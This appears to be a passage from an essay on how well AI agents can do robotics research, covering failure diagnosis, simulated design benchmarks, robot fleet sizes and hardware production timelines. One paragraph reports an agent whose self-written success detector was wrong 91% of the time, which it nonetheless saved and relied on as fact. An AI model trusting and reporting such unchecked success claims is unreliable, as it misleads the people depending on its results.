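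Jiaming Wang explains that this kind of research is easier in software because a failing test usually points to the cause, and the agent can change the code responsible and rerun the test with little effort to get an exact answer. In robotics, people have to build the means to do each of these. For example, a robot may fail to grip a jar because it parked in the wrong place two steps earlier, but the record will show a failed grip, not the parking error.

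An agent can also mislead itself. In one simulated run in *SEAR*, Opus 5 wrote a program to detect success. The program reported success 699 times and was wrong 91% of the time, but the agent saved its result as a fact and relied on it in later sessions. The run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

These failures reflect a weakness of current agents more than a physical limit. Everything in the kitchen happened in simulation, and a good engineer would probably have asked whether the robot could raise its torso. A researcher-level AI should be able to make most of the repairs people made, because finding a faulty measurement is part of research.

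Current agents have similar trouble with mechanical design. In *RLE-Bench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked them to design a wheeled base that could carry several kinds of robot arm. Most designs passed the structural checks, but none of the nine models they compared earned any credit for stability with the arm that gave the worst result. The instructions mentioned stability, and the agents had a simulator, so they could have found the problem without building anything. Ma and colleagues ran all their tests in simulation, so even a perfect score would not show that the machines work or last in reality.

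### Fewer trials, more robots and human hands

A good researcher can learn more from each trial. If a robot succeeds at each step of a task 90% of the time, it reaches the tenth step in only 39% of its attempts, and the other 61% provide no data on that step. In *ENPIRE*, the agents' programs therefore put the robot at the start of the hardest part of a task, such as the moment before it inserts a pin. The agents also wrote the scoring for each task, including a program that used two camera views to check whether a zip tie was fastened. When they moved from pins to inserting graphics cards into a motherboard, a written summary of what they had learned helped them succeed.

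Large fleets help most in showing that a robot is reliable. The search for a better policy speeds up less than proportionally, because later ideas depend on earlier results, as Xiao and colleagues found with eight robots. But a reliability test consists of separate trials, so a thousand robots can finish it nearly a thousand times faster than one. Enough robots exist for this. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 570,000 robotic arms and 16,000 humanoids in 2025, so a thousand arms is less than 0.2% of one year's production.

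A newly invented hand would not be available in such numbers. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine at the fastest, and two years or more in most Western countries. They also warn that makers of precision gears may lack the capacity to make the very small gears that fingers need. But a workshop could make a hundred test hands without a new factory, and those hands could complete 100,000 hours of trials in about six weeks. The trials could reveal common failures long before a company was ready to sell the hand.

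People could do much of the physical work at first. An AI could tell technicians which samples to make, how to wire them and what to measure, so a laboratory would need fewer experts and could run more experiments at once. The technicians would still work at human speed, and adding more of them would not shorten a month-long wear test.

Researcher-level AI would probably speed up work on controlling existing robots much more than work on new robot bodies. Agents can already test a new policy on a real arm in an afternoon, and they spend much of that time thinking. A new artificial skin or muscle needs several rounds of making samples and wearing them out, and even an excellent designer might need a year or more to produce one that lasts.
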